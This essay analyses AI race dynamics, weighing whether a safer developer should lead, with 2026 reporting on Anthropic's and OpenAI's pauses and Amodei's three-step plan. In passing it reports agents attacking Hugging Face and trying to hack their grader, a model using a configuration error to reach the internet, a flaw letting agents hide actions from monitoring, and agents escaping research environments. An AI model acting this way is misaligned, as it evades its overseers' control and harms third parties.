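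The evidence from 2026 doesn't establish which developer is safest. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But a company that looks harder finds more problems, so such counts can't rank developers.

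Evaluators with the same access to every company could make a fairer comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outsiders roughly the access that employees have. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

### A safer entrant in a more dangerous race

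A developer can be safer than all its rivals and still make the race more dangerous. Suppose two developers each have a 0.8 chance of building a safe system. A third enters with a 0.85 chance, and each of the three is equally likely to win. Whether the third developer's entry makes the race safer or more dangerous depends on how the original two respond.

| Original developers' safety after the entry | Overall chance of a safe result |
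|---|---|
| Rises to 0.83 | 0.837 |
| Stays at 0.80 | 0.817 |
| Falls to 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Falls to 0.75 | 0.783 |

Without the entrant, the chance of a safe result was 0.8. The entrant's own chance of a safe result is five percentage points higher, but its entry lowers the overall chance if it leads each of the other two developers to cut their safety by more than 2.5 points, because those two together still win two races out of three.

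Judging by the models, larger cuts in safety are possible. In the 2013 race model, adding a third developer to the running example lowered safety from 0.67 to 0.44. Even if the newcomer were completely safe and still won a third of the time, the overall chance of a safe result would be only about 0.63. This figure is rough because every team in the model chooses the same safety level, but it shows that a newcomer much safer than the others may still lower the overall chance of a safe result.

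Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a whole industry moves twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They lose less if AI speeds up their own work too.

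A careful developer might do more good by helping a rival than by trying to beat it. Grace built a simple model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts everything into capability. The careful player has an even chance of winning if it does the same, and no chance if it works only on safety. With the numbers Grace chose, working only on safety is still better, because it takes the rival halfway to full safety.

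That result depends on how much the careful player values the rival's win. As with OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, helping can be good for the world but bad for the helper. In the even race of the running example, the developer would give up its own chance of winning in order to raise the rival's safety from 0.8 to 0.9 only if it valued the rival's safe win at more than 80. A developer that races only for safety should find that trade attractive. If it still wants to lead, it must expect the rival to ignore its research or misuse a safe system, or have another motive for leading.

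### Do developers spend a lead on safety?

In theory, a developer with a lead can be careful with less risk of being overtaken, and in the 2013 model the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. A real leader can also use its advantage to extend its lead or increase its profits.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The end of voluntary pauses*, published in Transformer, reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A developer that stops while level with a rival may lose the race, which is a reason for the exception. But when rivals are close together, the exception covers most situations in which a pause would matter.

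In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during this pause the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

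OpenAI took these steps after finding that something had gone wrong. They are good evidence that a leading company will stop briefly after finding a problem, but weaker evidence that it will slow down without one.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence on that point, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and promised to wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company delayed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before letting a newly trained model help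 develop more powerful ones. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had introduced two new models three weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, ABC News reported. A single day's price can't show what the delay cost, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors would punish any company that slowed down.

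The longer a developer's lead, the more time it can spend on safety without falling behind. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But leads among American companies are short, and a developer that used up a three-month lead would gain only a quarter of a year. American companies together are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so giving up that entire lead would gain them a year at most. On Amodei's numbers, then, a lead is not enough, and most of the extra time has to come from an agreement or a law that slows several developers at once.

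### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's September plan has three steps, and a company can take only the first alone. In that step, each company gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

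Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect the public from customers who misuse it, but not from a model that escapes during training or testing. OpenAI's research model had not been released when it got onto the internet. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

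The Chinese reaction was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a plan that slows both countries but keeps the United States permanently ahead.

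In November Amodei moved from voluntary steps to proposing legislation that would let regulators block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Some safety experts thought this would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

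Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would discover this. That is a serious gap, because the people who would have to reach this conclusion chose their careers believing it was false. A promise to stop would be easier to trust if the company named a test result that would trigger it and an outsider to judge that result.

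### How much sharing the argument needs

The last premise can be weaker than it sounds. The argument only requires *A* · *s1* to exceed *B* · *s2*, so the developer doesn't have to give everything away, through a windfall clause or otherwise. With safety levels of 0.9 and 0.8, and the rival's safe win worth 100 to the world, the developer's safe win must be worth more than about 89. If a safer developer kept noticeably more for itself than its rival, its win could therefore be worse for the world.

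### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the argument as it applies to nations. It claims that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. For most of its case, it accepts that AGI is possible soon and that controlling it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

One analysis of racing begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The analysis then argues that both payoffs from racing, the 2 and the 4, are too high.

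A race between two sides is worse than it looks because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. An AI might seize control, or its owner might use it to dominate everyone else. A country that feared losing might start a war. Rapid changes might overwhelm institutions one after another, or people might gradually hand over power to machines until they could not get it back. Technical work on making AI follow its makers' intentions mainly addresses the first danger. If each of the five had a 5 percent chance, the risk of at least one would be about 23 percent, and eliminating the first would lower it only to about 19 percent. The other four need laws, treaties and public debate, which are harder to speed up than research.

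Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to show when a model is too dangerous to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such a warning has little value to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. The same applies to a careful company in the lead if its rivals are close behind.

The payoff from racing alone may be lower too. AGI may let the leader dominate only opponents whose AI is far behind, and a long lead is hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies were at level 2 or 3 when the paper appeared, and only level 5 would stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Rivals that saw defeat coming might also sabotage or bomb a data centre. And if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might lose control of its system before using it against anyone.

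After these corrections, each side gets 1 if both race, and a side that races alone gets 3, the same as if neither raced. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But at these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races (1 instead of 0), so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

The conclusion therefore also depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that racing provokes the other side to race. Suppose the rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 30 percent chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.6. If the chances are 50 and 40 percent instead, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.8. The strength of the case against racing thus depends on how much a country's choice influences its rival's, and the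 paper takes no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race.

The paper suggests two ways to increase that influence. One is for countries to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, known as mutually assured AI malfunction. This might gain time, but if projects became hard to hack, the threat would depend on missiles, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data centre could start a war. The other, which the paper favours, is agreements with verification and strong penalties, though it concedes that few people have worked out what those penalties would be.

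These objections apply to a developer that gives up safety for speed. A company could answer that it wants to lead without giving up safety. The objections then matter only to the extent that it must give up safety to stay ahead.

### What would be lost by staying out

One answer to the case against racing is that a company at the frontier can change how others behave. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is another example. In the entry table, this influence would move the race towards the top row. But Amodei also says that a company that is not in the lead can have this influence, though less of it. thezvi concludes from this that Anthropic could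 have much of the influence from second place, without encouraging others to race for first.

Another argument for leading is that safety researchers need advanced models. *Against racing to AGI* fairly sets out two reasons: results from weak systems may not hold for stronger ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers already have plenty to study, which is a reason to slow down now. They still need access to the best models, but they can have it without working for the first company to build them.

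The danger of leaving the lead to others is the hardest point to answer. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the world if the developer achieves it but only 50 if an authoritarian rival does, and each system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. An even race is then worth 60 to the world. If the developer drops out and the rival carries on, that value falls to 40. Taking part would be worthwhile even if it lowered both systems' chance of being safe to about 0.54.

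Many people outside the United States would reject those values, and a Chinese developer could make the same calculation about its American rivals. The calculation also considers only two options, taking part or dropping out. A developer six to 12 months ahead of its authoritarian rivals can spend some of that time on tests and still finish before them, so fear of those rivals is a poor reason to skip tests to beat another American company by a few weeks.
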